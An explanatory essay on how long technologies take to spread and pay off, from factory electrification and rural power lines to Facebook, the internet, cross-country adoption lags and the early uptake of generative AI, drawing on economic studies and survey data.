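Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college over the next two and a half years before admitting the general public. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched the opening dates at 775 colleges with a long-running national survey of student health. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which they put at about 22% of the effect of losing a job. Severe depression rose by about 7% and anxiety disorders by about 20%. More students said that poor mental health had hurt their academic work.

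Facebook opened first at selective colleges, whose students differ from those elsewhere. Braghieri and colleagues address this by comparing changes within each college over time. They report that, before Facebook opened, mental health had been moving in parallel at the colleges that got it early and those that got it late. The effect was also larger among students more likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those living off campus or carrying credit card debt.

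A second objection is that Facebook in 2004 was a college directory without a news feed, so we can learn little from it about social media today. The 2018 experiment with closed accounts partly answers this, because it tested a very different version of the site and found an effect of about the same size as on the early one. Leaving Facebook for four weeks raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. But both studies covered adults on Facebook, so neither can settle how newer video apps affect younger teenagers.

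The decline in mental health appeared within a year or two of Facebook's arrival at a college, but at least four years after most young adults were online. The longer delay was the time it took for someone to invent the service. Dating apps and Zoom also came years after the internet, so part of the lag after 2000 was the time needed to invent new ways to use it.

### Why some changes took five years and others twenty

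Courtship changed quickly because each new group of single people could start by looking for partners online, without giving up an established habit. Newspaper readers had a routine, often a subscription, and many older readers kept both for life. Advertisers had less reason to stay. They set their budgets every year and could see how much a free listing saved them, so they left well before the readers did.

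Online shops needed warehouses, stock systems and drivers within a day or two of most customers, while a dating site needed only servers and members. Amazon began its Prime two-day delivery service in 2005, ten years after it opened, and groceries needed refrigerated storage even closer to buyers. A lack of roads and garages held back the car in a similar way, and computers raised productivity only after factories had spent years reorganising.

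Government rules both sped up and slowed the internet's effect on daily life. Until a Supreme Court decision in 2018, an American state could make a seller collect its sales tax only if the seller had a physical presence there. This made online goods cheaper, but for years it also gave Amazon a reason to keep warehouses out of some large states, which slowed delivery. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, paid for video appointments mainly when the patient lived in a rural area and travelled to a clinic for the call. The government suspended those limits in March 2020, which let patients see a doctor from home.

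The pandemic forced everyone to switch to online shopping and remote work together, but its lasting effect depended on what had been holding people back. Shoppers could already buy online whether or not others did, so they learned little from the crisis, and the online share of sales returned to its earlier trend. Office workers could not easily work at home while colleagues and clients met in person. Once they had all learned to work remotely, the share of days worked at home stayed at more than twice its old trend.

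Dating declined during the pandemic, although it was already largely online. *Singleness and The Pandemic Dating Recession* (Rosenfeld, 2025) found that the share of American adults who were single rose from 18.9% in 2017 to 24.3% in 2022, mostly because people had difficulty forming new relationships. People who matched online still had to meet in person, and the pandemic had made meeting strangers risky.

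## Electricity in homes and factories

Economists who argue that major inventions take decades to bring large benefits usually cite electricity. American factories began using electric motors in about 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s. Half of American households had electricity by 1925, yet most of the fall in women's housework came after 1965. The delay in factories was mostly the time motors took to spread, while most of the delay in homes came after the majority of families had electricity.

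### From shafts to motors

Until the late nineteenth century, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines in most factories. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how this system determined the layout of the building, because machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work. All the shafts turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were busy, and a fault in the engine could stop the whole factory. Turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

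The first electric motors in factories replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill gained cheap power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor did not change.

Some manufacturers then divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft, a system called group drive. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. A factory with group drive could run one department while the others were idle, and it typically burned 20–25% less coal. But energy made up only 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of total costs.

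The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. This needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet its machine's peak demand, while the machines in a group rarely all peaked at once. But it let managers remove the shafts and arrange machines in the order of the work. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor, roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, and workers had better light and finer control of speed. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same space, machines and workers. These reports probably overstate the gains, since satisfied firms had more reason to speak at engineers' meetings.

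Unit drive took about 20 more years to become common. Few owners would scrap a working plant, so the new system went mainly into new buildings. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines to take a motor, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range. Engineers were still debating group drive versus unit drive in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine used line shafts until 1962.

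Power supply was another obstacle. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, which only larger firms could afford. By 1919, they bought the electricity for 57% of it. A history from the Corporation for National Research Initiatives explains that buying from a central station let small firms pay only for what they used, without the cost of their own engine or generator.

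### The productivity jump of the 1920s

The table combines Devine's figures for motors with the productivity estimates he takes from the economist John Kendrick, converted here to 1899 = 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 87 | 111 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
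| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Output per hour rose by 28% in the 20 years before 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. Output per unit of capital had been falling for decades, but it rose by half in the 1920s. Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, would be expected to cause this reversal because it did away with shafts, allowed lighter buildings and let materials move through the plant faster.

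Total factor productivity (TFP) measures output relative to labour and capital together. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that TFP in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades below 1%. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. The exception was transport equipment, where TFP had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade, when Ford introduced its assembly line.

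Electricity was probably not the only cause of the rise in manufacturing productivity during the 1920s. If every American factory had switched to unit drive in that decade and gained 30%, the upper end of Crocker's usual range, manufacturing total factor productivity would have risen by 30%, but it rose by 76%. Crocker's reports came before most factories had been able to build around motors, so his range may be too low, but the gains would have to be far above it to explain the whole rise.

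David and Wright also point to a change in the labour market. More than a million immigrants a year had arrived from Europe in the decade before 1914. The First World War and then new laws in the early 1920s ended that, and hourly industrial pay rose to 50–70% above its level of a decade earlier, relative to other prices. Higher pay gave employers more reason to keep their workers, hire high school graduates and organise the work carefully. Ford's production methods were spreading in the same years.

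Electric motors began supplying more than half of factory power in about 1918, 35 years after their first use. Productivity jumped almost immediately afterwards, so the lag between majority use and its effects was close to zero. But nobody counted how many factories had unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Devine infers from textbooks and trade debates that it became the usual system only after the First World War.

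### David's comparison with computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that it was too early to be disappointed. Electricity, which dynamos generate, had also done little for factory productivity by 1900, about 20 years after the first central power stations. Forecasters now apply David's argument to artificial intelligence.

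According to David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, computers supplied 0.56% of the services that American firms got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. By this measure, computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as electric motors had in factories at the start of the 20th century. David also writes that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it is more than halfway to full adoption.

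A simple version of the algebra shows why. Suppose a new method cuts the cost of a unit of output by a share s, and firms make a share f of all output with it. The average cost is then 1 − sf of its old level, and productivity grows each year by

growth = s × (yearly rise in f) / (1 − sf)

On a logistic curve, f rises fastest when it reaches 50%. Productivity growth peaks slightly later, at 54% if the new method saves 30%, because the denominator is still shrinking. If f instead measures the share of labour and capital used with the new method, the peak comes slightly before the halfway point, at 46%. Either way, a technology at 10 or 15% should have had only a modest effect so far.

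The economist Jack Triplett objected that computers were getting cheaper much faster than electricity ever had, so the slow spread of the dynamo was a poor guide to the spread of computers. David replied that, by his estimate, the price of computer services, including software, fell by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993, compared with 7.0% a year for electric power between 1899 and 1948. Triplett thought this estimate understated the fall in computer prices. David's better reply is that firms take a long time to reorganise, however cheap the machines become.

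David also found that motors in 1899–1914 and computers in 1979–97 spread at nearly the same rate, about 26% a year. This match is weaker than it looks, because he extrapolated the 1997 computer figure from 1992. He warned that such resemblances are probably coincidences and that the history of electricity could not guarantee a computer boom.

*Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) compared electricity use in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. It found no general boost to productivity, and the gains varied widely between countries and industries.

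David and Wright's own comparison is more favourable but also shows large differences between countries. TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% in 1924–37. In Japan it rose from 2.2% a year in 1908–20 to 4.3% in the 1920s, then fell back to 2.2%. By 1930 Japanese factories had gone further in switching to electricity than American ones, yet their productivity growth had risen by much less. Electricity seems to have helped in all three countries, but wages, schooling and management probably determined how much.

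Not every new source of power requires a long reorganisation. Devine notes that when American manufacturers moved from water to steam, they kept the same shafts and belts and made no comparable changes to their factories.

### The computer boom and the productivity J-curve

American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s. Measured total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.63% a year between 1995 and 2004, according to *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018). In the 1920s, TFP in the whole private economy rose by about 22%, or 2.0% a year, so the two booms were closer in size than the figures for manufacturing suggest. But the computer boom lasted only about ten years, and TFP growth fell to 0.40% a year between 2005 and 2017. David and Wright regard the 1920s as the start of a period of fast growth that lasted into the 1970s.

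Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that official statistics mismeasure productivity when firms adopt a technology that requires reorganisation. TFP growth is whatever growth in output remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Firms that install computers also train staff, rewrite procedures and adapt software. The statistics count the hours spent on this work but mostly omit the lasting asset it creates.

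Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. One year, ten of them redesign the firm's procedures, so output falls to 90 and measured productivity drops by 10%, although the firm has also produced a better system. The next year all 100 return to production, the new system raises output to 115, and measured productivity jumps by 28%. Productivity is now 15% above its starting level, but part of that gain is a return on the earlier work, which the statistics never counted as an investment. Measured productivity first dips too low and then rises too fast, in the shape of a J. Once this kind of investment grows no faster than the stock of assets it has built up, the two errors cancel out.

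Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the missing investment. Earlier research had found that each dollar of a firm's computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4, and they attributed the excess mostly to hidden assets such as training. Assuming a ratio of $10 to $1, they estimated that the true level of total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017.

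Those gaps depend heavily on the ratio, which could also reflect market power or investors' optimism. The gap for computers and software becomes noticeable only in the 1990s, so it does not explain what Solow saw in 1987. The model does not explain the slowdown after 2004 either. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' first draft, the correction raised growth by 0.90 percentage points a year before the slowdown but by only 0.45 after it, which made the slowdown larger. That draft gave a larger gap for 2017 than the revised version.

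### Cities first, farms last

Thomas Edison opened a power station in Lower Manhattan in 1882, but only 8% of American homes had electricity in 1907. Farms then fell behind other homes, according to the Census Bureau's historical statistics.

| Year | All homes | Homes not on farms | Farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 35% | 47% | 2% |
| 1930 | 68% | 85% | 10% |
| 1935 | 68% | 84% | 13% |
| 1940 | 79% | 91% | 33% |
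| 1945 | 85% | 93% | 48% |
| 1950 | 94% | 97% | 78% |

Half of non-farm homes had electricity by about 1921, but farms did not reach that share until about 1945. Cars had followed the opposite pattern, with farm states overtaking the cities by 1919. A farmer could buy a Model T whatever the neighbours did, but could not get electricity without a line to the farm.

Private utilities estimated that a rural line cost $1,500 to $2,000 a mile. With three farms to the mile, that was at least $500 per farm, about the price of a new Ford, and companies often asked farmers to pay it in advance. The utilities also doubted that farms would use enough power to repay the investment. Even supporters of farm electrification could be vague about its uses. An essay from the University of Houston describes a 1926 book whose author suggested electric grindstones and milking machines but had no clear idea how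 much power farmers would need.

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration by executive order in May 1935, and Congress made it permanent the next year. The agency expected to lend mainly to private companies, but few were interested. A committee of utility executives told the agency that almost all farms that needed electricity for major work already had it. Farmers formed cooperatives instead, and the agency lent them the money to build lines and wire houses.

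The agency's engineers cut the cost of a line to under $1,000 a mile with standard designs, lighter construction and longer gaps between poles. The loans ran for up to 25 years at about 3% interest. On those terms, a mile of line that cost $1,000 to build took about $57 a year to repay, or $1.60 a month for each of three farms sharing the line.

Between 1935 and 1940, the share of farms with electricity rose from 13% to 33%, an increase of about 1.1 million farms. The cooperatives accounted for only part of this growth, serving about 288,000 households by 1939. Private companies must have connected many of the other farms, and some built lines partly to keep cooperatives out. The recovery from the Depression would also have brought some new lines without the programme.

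The economists Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback compared changes in counties that received different amounts of lending during the 1930s. Counties with more loans had higher crop output and productivity, and their land values held up better, but the loans had much smaller effects outside farming. Farmers had to organise to get the loans, so some of the difference may reflect more active communities.

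### Why housework did not shrink as expected

Electricity could save hours of housework. In a test that the Rural Electrification Administration reported in the 1940s, a farm woman took about four hours to wash 38 pounds of laundry by hand and four and a half hours to iron it. With electric appliances, she washed it in 41 minutes and ironed it in an hour and three-quarters, saving about six hours in total.

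In *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), the economist Valerie Ramey combined time diaries and other records from 1900 to 2005. She estimated that working-age women did about six hours a week less housework and child care in 1965 than in 1900. The time saved on a weekly load like the one in the test would account for the whole fall, even without any savings from vacuum cleaners, refrigerators, gas stoves or running water. One farm woman's laundry does not represent the average well, since many city families had sent their washing out, but other tasks must have taken up much of the time that machines saved.

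The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explained in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that much of the labour saved by new household equipment had been done by people other than the housewife. Husbands had chopped wood, children had carried water, and servants or laundresses had done the washing. Once a family had a modern stove, running water and a washing machine, one woman could do all this work, and increasingly she did. Families also came to expect cleaner clothes and more varied meals. The car added to the work, because shops stopped delivering and housewives drove to fetch the goods themselves.

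Time diaries support Cowan's argument. The sociologist Joann Vanek found in 1974 that full-time housewives did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s, while women with paid jobs did about 26. Average hours for all women could therefore fall as more of them took paid jobs, even though housewives worked as long as before.

Ramey estimates that women's household work fell by a further 12 hours a week, approximately, between 1965 and 2005. This fall began 40 years after half of American homes had electricity, and appliances were only one cause. More women also had paid jobs, families were smaller, and people bought more prepared food. Appliances may have made it easier for women to take those jobs, but the diaries alone cannot show how many would have taken them without appliances.

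Between 1900 and 2005, women's housework fell by 18 hours a week, but men's rose by about 13, so a man and a woman together did only about five hours less. Average housework per person, including children, rose slightly, probably because children, who do little of it, had become a smaller share of the population.

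## Whether new technologies spread faster than old ones

New technologies reach most countries sooner after their invention than old ones did, but the usual figures exaggerate the difference. Fink and colleagues estimate that the average country began using steamships 119 years after their invention and 4G mobile networks two years after theirs. In a popular chart, cars took 74 years to spread from 10% to 90% of American households and colour television took 19, but most of that gap has causes other than faster adoption.

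### Dating a technology's arrival from its growth

Few datasets record the year in which a technology first reached a country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated it for 15 technologies in 166 countries from yearly totals, such as the number of cars or the amount of electricity generated. They relied on the tendency of a new technology's use to grow very fast at first, in percentage terms, and then more slowly. Leaving out the adjustment for income, their equation is roughly

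ln(use) = a + bt + c × ln(t − T)

Here t is the year, T is the year the technology arrived, b is a trend that all countries share, and a reflects how heavily the country uses the technology. Use grows each year by b + c/(t − T). If c is 1, a country whose use is growing 10 percentage points a year faster than the shared trend got the technology about 10 years before year t, and one growing 2.5 points faster got it about 40 years before. The adoption lag is T minus the invention date. Since a has no effect on growth, how heavily a country uses the technology does not affect the estimate of when it arrived.

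In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) illustrate the method with steam and motor ships. From the growth of each country's merchant fleet, they estimate that these ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The lags from the first American steamboat patent in 1788 range from 25 to 171 years. Steamships had called at Nigerian ports since the 1850s, but Nigeria founded its national shipping line only in 1959. The estimated date therefore depends on the measure used, here a country's own fleet.

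The average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption is 45 years in the published paper and 47 in the 2008 version. In the 2008 version, the lag was on average 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later, and this trend was almost the same before and after 1950. If that is right, adoption began to speed up long before computers or the post-war growth of world trade.

An adoption lag ends when a technology arrives, which can be long before most people use it. By the 2008 estimates, the car arrived in the United States around 1900, about 26 years before half of households owned one.

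### Arrival dates converged but depth of use did not

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017, published as an article in 2018), Comin and Mestieri applied the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found a mean lag of 42 years. They also tested the method's main assumption, that c is the same in every country. When they let c vary, they could not reject the assumption in 94% of cases.

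They then compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although the group includes Japan, with the rest of the world. Their fitted trends imply that a technology invented in 1820 typically took 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 to reach a country elsewhere. One invented in 1983 took 11 and 14 years, so the gap shrank from about 42 years to 3.

The gap between Western and non-Western countries in depth of use, however, has widened. The same kind of calculation implies that non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55% as heavily as Western ones, and a technology invented in 1983 only about 24% as heavily. These figures already allow for differences in income. Letting demand for technology rise faster or slower than income only slightly lowers the rate of divergence, from 0.50% to 0.44% for each later year of invention.

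The ratio of average incomes in Western countries to those in other countries rose from 1.9 in 1820 to 7.2 in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that two trends, in how late technologies arrived and in how much they were used, would produce about three-quarters of that increase. In their calculation, late arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century and light use in the twentieth. They do not try to explain why countries diverged in how much they used new technologies.

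### Thirty-one technologies

Fink and colleagues added electric cars, solar and wind power, and three generations of mobile network. The average lag across all 31 technologies is 41 years. The last column of the table shows how many of the countries with data had estimates that passed a quality test.

| Technology | Invention date used | Mean lag (years) | Standard deviation | Earliest tenth of countries | Latest tenth of countries | Countries that passed |
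|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 21 | 19 or less | 71 or more | 73 of 118 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 22 | 12 or less | 66 or more | 60 of 121 |
| Air passengers | 1903 | 28 | 17 | 6 or less | 53 or more | 39 of 96 |
| PCs | 1973 | 14 | 2 | 11 or less | 17 or more | 63 of 64 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 4 | 1 or less | 9 or more | 43 of 45 |
| 4G | 2009 | 2 | 2 | −1 or less | 4 or more | 32 of 54 |

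The average lag shrank, and lags varied less between countries. Some lags for 4G are negative because the method dated its arrival in those countries to before its commercial launch in Norway, which is a sign of how rough the estimates are.

The paper's abstract gives an average lag of 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 years for those from after 2000. The 15-year figure does not fit the study's only two technologies from after 2000, 3G and 4G, which average 7 and 2 years. It is closer to the average for everything invented since 1950, about 17 years. WIPO (2026), which published the study, goes further in publicity for its 2026 flagship report, contrasting the decades that the telegraph and the car needed with innovations that people can now use almost instantly worldwide.

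### Why the newest lags look so short

Data that end in 2023 cannot show a lag of more than 14 years for a technology invented in 2009, and the method makes the limit shorter still. Comin and Hobijn dropped any country with ten or fewer yearly observations of a technology. Their data ended in 2003, so a country could enter the sample for PCs only if its figures began by 1993, 20 years after the invention date. For the internet the limit was 10 years. The longest lags in their 2008 estimates were close to those limits, at about 19 years for PCs and 11 for the internet. Countries with later figures are missing. The 4G estimates probably have a similar bias, since they start from 54 countries, although most of the others in the study also had 4G by 2023.

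Newer technologies could appear to spread faster simply because the countries that will adopt them late are missing from the data. If every technology spread to new countries at the same steady pace, taking 215 years to reach them all, researchers in 2003 would have seen only the countries reached by then. The average lag among those countries would be half the time since invention, or about 107 years for steamships (1788) and 10 for the internet (1983). The average would fall by five years for each decade later a technology was invented, slightly more than the 4.3 that Comin and Hobijn found. Their actual averages were 118 years for steamships and 8 for the internet.

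The number of countries that still lacked a technology is a better test. At that steady pace, only about 8% of countries would have had the internet 17 years after 1983, but nearly every country had some connection by the end of 2000. The choice of invention date can't explain this difference. Even counting from the first ARPANET message in 1969, the internet reached nearly every country within 31 years, while electricity took 54 years to reach half of the countries with usable estimates. Newer technologies therefore did reach countries faster, but how much faster is uncertain.

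The quality test may also lengthen the estimated lags of old technologies. Of Fink and colleagues' 2,233 estimates, 1,275 (57%) passed. The test rejects any estimate that puts a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention, but it has no matching upper limit. In the 2008 version of Comin and Hobijn's paper, about nine in ten failures were estimates that fell too early. This happened mostly because the data were noisy or began long after the technology arrived, so it was common for old technologies and rare for new ones. Half of the estimates for cars failed, but only one of 64 for PCs. Some of the rejected countries may really have got the technology late, so nobody knows how much this matters.

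### Coverage is not use

The mobile series count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they use it. A 4G operator can cover a capital city by adding equipment to existing masts, so the short lags are unsurprising. Coverage figures are even less suitable for measuring depth of use, because someone who never goes online counts as much as someone who watches videos all day.

WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* concludes that the gap in depth of use between rich and poor countries first widened and is now narrowing. But the narrowing appears only for technologies invented after 1990, and the study includes just three of those: 2G, 3G and 4G. By its measure, developing countries use 4G 35% more heavily than advanced ones. For technologies that the data count in users or machines, the study puts developing countries at 43% of the advanced level for mobile phones,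 44% for the internet and 50% for PCs.

The study's overall estimate that developing countries use technologies 53% as heavily as advanced ones is probably also too high. The average appears to include the advanced economies, whose use is 100% by definition. Without them, it would be about 43%.

The finding that lags have fallen by 5.7% per year of invention since 1990, compared with 0.9% before, comes from the same three mobile networks, which are successive versions of one technology. The estimate for advanced economies uses only 12 observations, so Fink and colleagues advise caution in comparing rich and poor countries.

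### Prototypes and product launches

Fink and colleagues measure the lag for 2G, 3G and 4G from the first commercial service, but for cars, aircraft and solar power from an early working version. This shortens the lag for the mobile networks, regardless of how fast they spread.

The study gives electric cars an average lag of 37 years, with a standard deviation of only one year, because it dates them from a 1973 prototype and its figures for them begin in 2010. The average lag would be about zero if counted from 2010, when Nissan began selling the Leaf, and more than a century if counted from the 1890s. A graph on The Computer Boys, a website on the history of computing, shows early electric-car ownership peaking in about 1920. The internet's average lag is 6 years counted from the switch to TCP/IP in 1983, but it would be 20 years counted from ARPANET's first message, which is longer than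 the lag for PCs.

Some popular comparisons also date old and new technologies from different stages of development. In 2014 the news site Vox published a graph of how long each technology took to get from invention to use by a quarter of Americans. It dated television from 1926 and the internet from 1991. Gizmodo's *No, Tech Adoption Is Not Speeding Up* objected that 1926 was the year of a public demonstration, while the web in 1991 was close to a product that people could use. Television reached a quarter of homes in about 1951, 25 years after the demonstration. The internet reached a quarter of adults in about 1997, 6 years after 1991 but 28 years after ARPANET's first message in 1969.

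### The car's 74 years

The best-known evidence that new technologies spread faster than old ones is a chart of the share of American households that own each of a dozen or more products, in which the later curves look steeper. Reaction Wheel's *The Illusion of Acceleration* (2024) traces the chart to W. Michael Cox and Richard Alm of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, who published an early version in 1997 and the famous one in the New York Times in 2008. The Harvard Business Review later redrew it to argue that adoption was speeding up. Neither publication gave a source for the data.

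Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2017), a similar dataset, does list its 16 sources, which include a 1942 study of transport building, Pew surveys and a market-research firm. Some lines combine two sources. For example, the figures for washing machines and dishwashers come from the Census Bureau after 1992 and from an economics paper before that.

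Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* concludes from the chart that the car took 74 years to go from about 10% to 90% of households, the telephone 66, the stove 54 and colour television 19. Registrations suggest that a tenth of households had a car by about 1915, which would put 90% ownership at about 1989.

The car took 74 years to spread if the endpoint is 90% of all households, but 55 years if it is 90% of the car's own ceiling. In 2020, 8.5% of households still had no vehicle, so the ceiling is about 91.5%. Ownership reached 90% of that ceiling, or 82% of households, in 1970.

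The Depression and the Second World War account for another large part. About 57% of households had a car in 1929 and 59% in 1950. Leaving out those 21 years brings the total down to 34 years. This may overcorrect, because sales could have slowed in the 1930s even without a Depression. Together, the two corrections reduce the car's gap with colour television from 55 years to 15.

Colour television also had an easier start than the car. Most families who bought a colour set already had a black-and-white one, along with electricity, an aerial and programmes to watch, whereas a first-time car buyer in 1915 often had no paved road to drive on.

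### Faster and slower spreads in American homes

Measuring how long each product took to go from about a tenth of households or adults to about half avoids the ceiling problem, because every product in the table got well past half.

| Technology | Starting share | Later share | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 8% (1907) | 50% (1925) | 18 |
| Car | about 10% (1915) | 50% (about 1926) | 11 |
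| Refrigerator | 8% (1930) | 44% (end of the 1930s) | about 9 |
| Television | 8% (1950) | 59% (1954) | 4 |
| Home computer | 8% (1984) | 51% (2000) | 16 |
| Internet | 14% (1995) | 52% (2000) | 5 |
| Home broadband | 15% (2003) | 51% (2007) | under 5 |

The figures for refrigerators and television come from Gizmodo. Adoption times fell steadily until the 1950s, but the home computer then took almost as long as electricity. Television spread at least as fast as the internet did more than 40 years later. Reaction Wheel gets a similar result for the time taken to go from 10% to 75% of households, which was 9 years for television, 12 for radio and 24 for the PC.

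A product that runs on existing wires can also spread much faster than one that needs new ones. Observational Epidemiology (2012), a statistics blog, points out that the curves for electricity and the telephone mostly show how quickly companies built lines. It also argues that radio reached nearly every home with electricity in about a decade. A decade may be slightly too short, since about 40% of homes had a radio in 1930 and 68% had electricity, so at most six in ten homes with electricity had a radio. But those homes were taking up radio much faster than the 40% suggests. The early internet had the same advantage because it could use existing telephone lines.

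The mix of products on the chart has changed too. Expensive machines such as dishwashers spread slowly whenever they appeared, and more of the recent products are small and cheap. Products that spread slowly are also less likely to be on the chart while they are new. A reader of Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science (2012), another blog, noted that a product now spreading as slowly as the stove did between 1900 and 1915 might not seem worth plotting. The cross-country data have the same bias, because late-adopting countries are missing for the newest technologies.

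### What is left of the acceleration

Some of the acceleration in American homes remains after these corrections. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, a study of 31 electrical household products between 1923 and 1996, fitted a separate logistic curve, with its own ceiling, to each product. A product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, compared with 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980. Adoption speed therefore rose by about 2% a year.

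After adjusting for purchasing power, unemployment, demographic change and the type of product, the study found no remaining trend toward faster adoption. Households did buy new products more quickly, but this result suggests that they did so mainly because they were richer and the products had changed, and that adoption would not keep speeding up if incomes stopped growing.

Products that needed large investments in infrastructure, such as television and mobile phones, spread faster than others once they had reached 5% of households. Building a network can delay the start of a technology's spread without slowing what follows. Television, for example, had almost no viewers for two decades after its first demonstration, then reached most homes within a few years.

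Reaction Wheel suggests that the speed of adoption rises and falls in waves. The first products of a new kind spread slowly because buyers find them unfamiliar and the supporting systems do not exist. Later ones, such as the video recorder among electrical goods or the smartphone in computing, spread faster because they build on what came before. This would explain why the PC spread so much more slowly than television, but two waves are too few to test the idea.

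Fast adoption is a poor guide to a product's importance. About a third of American households owned an electric carving knife in 1971, seven years after its invention. The electric blender took three times as long to reach that share, but far more homes have a blender than an electric carving knife today.

Newer technologies have reached countries faster than older ones did, but it is less clear that they have come into wide use faster. In *World Technology Usage Lags* (2006), Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that 32 of 112 countries had no more cars per person in 1970 than the United States had in 1908. In 2002, 51 of 123 countries used the internet less than Americans had at any time since web browsers appeared in 1993. Poor countries seemed to be less far behind in newer technologies, but Comin and colleagues could not tell whether this was real, because many countries' use was below any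 level in the American records, so they could calculate only a minimum lag. Nearly every country had an internet connection by 2000, but it took until 2018 or 2019 for half of the world's people to be online.

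## Generative AI compared with earlier technologies

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other material on request. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, was the first such product that large numbers of ordinary people used. About half of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by early 2025, a little over two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet took five years from its commercial opening to reach half of adults. But in spring 2026 workers used generative AI during only about 6% of their working hours, and studies conflict on whether it has reduced employment.

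### Copying the 1984 computer question

Most of the American figures come from the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, who wanted to compare the use of generative AI with earlier figures for computers. In 1984 the Census Bureau began asking workers whether they used a computer for their job. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming asked an almost identical question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and another about use outside work. They surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online in August 2024 and 5,000 more that November.

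The survey company recruits from a panel of about 15 million people who signed up to answer questions, so the respondents are not a random sample. Bick and colleagues therefore set targets for age, education, income and other characteristics, and weighted the answers to match the government's main labour survey. People on online panels may still be more interested in technology than others. To check, Bick and colleagues asked the same questions in a different online survey in December 2024, and the results differed by about a point. A Pew survey that recruited people by post, including some without internet access, found that 27% of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT in February 2024, while Bick and colleagues found 29% later that year.

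One study estimated that 39.6% of working-age adults used generative AI in late 2024, and that 26.5% of workers used it for their job. To compare this with earlier technologies, the researchers measured adoption of the personal computer from August 1981, when IBM released its PC, and of the internet from April 1995. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

By this count, 25% of workers used a computer three years after the IBM PC, and about the same share used generative AI two years after ChatGPT. Outside work, 34% of adults used generative AI, compared with 5% who had used a computer at the same stage. Early PCs were expensive, while ChatGPT has a free version that runs on a phone or computer people already own. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, a summary of the first survey, the internet took about five years and the PC about 12 to reach the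 share of people that generative AI reached in two.

### Why 40% became 45%

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), as published in *Management Science*, reports that 45% of working-age adults used generative AI in late 2024, rather than the earlier estimate of 39.6%. The difference comes from Bick and colleagues re-estimating their results, not from growth in use, since both figures cover the same period. The October 2025 revision of the working paper already had the higher figure. The estimated share of workers using generative AI for their job in August 2024 also rose, from about 28% in the first version to 33.3%.

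The abstracts of the later versions give no reason for the change. One possible cause is that the 2024 survey first defined generative AI and asked whether people had heard of it, and the 25.5% who said no skipped the remaining questions. If about a fifth of them did use it, perhaps without knowing the term, the total would rise from 39.6% to 45%. A change in the weights could have had the same effect. The published version also concludes that generative AI spread faster at work than the PC did, whereas the working paper concluded that it spread as fast.

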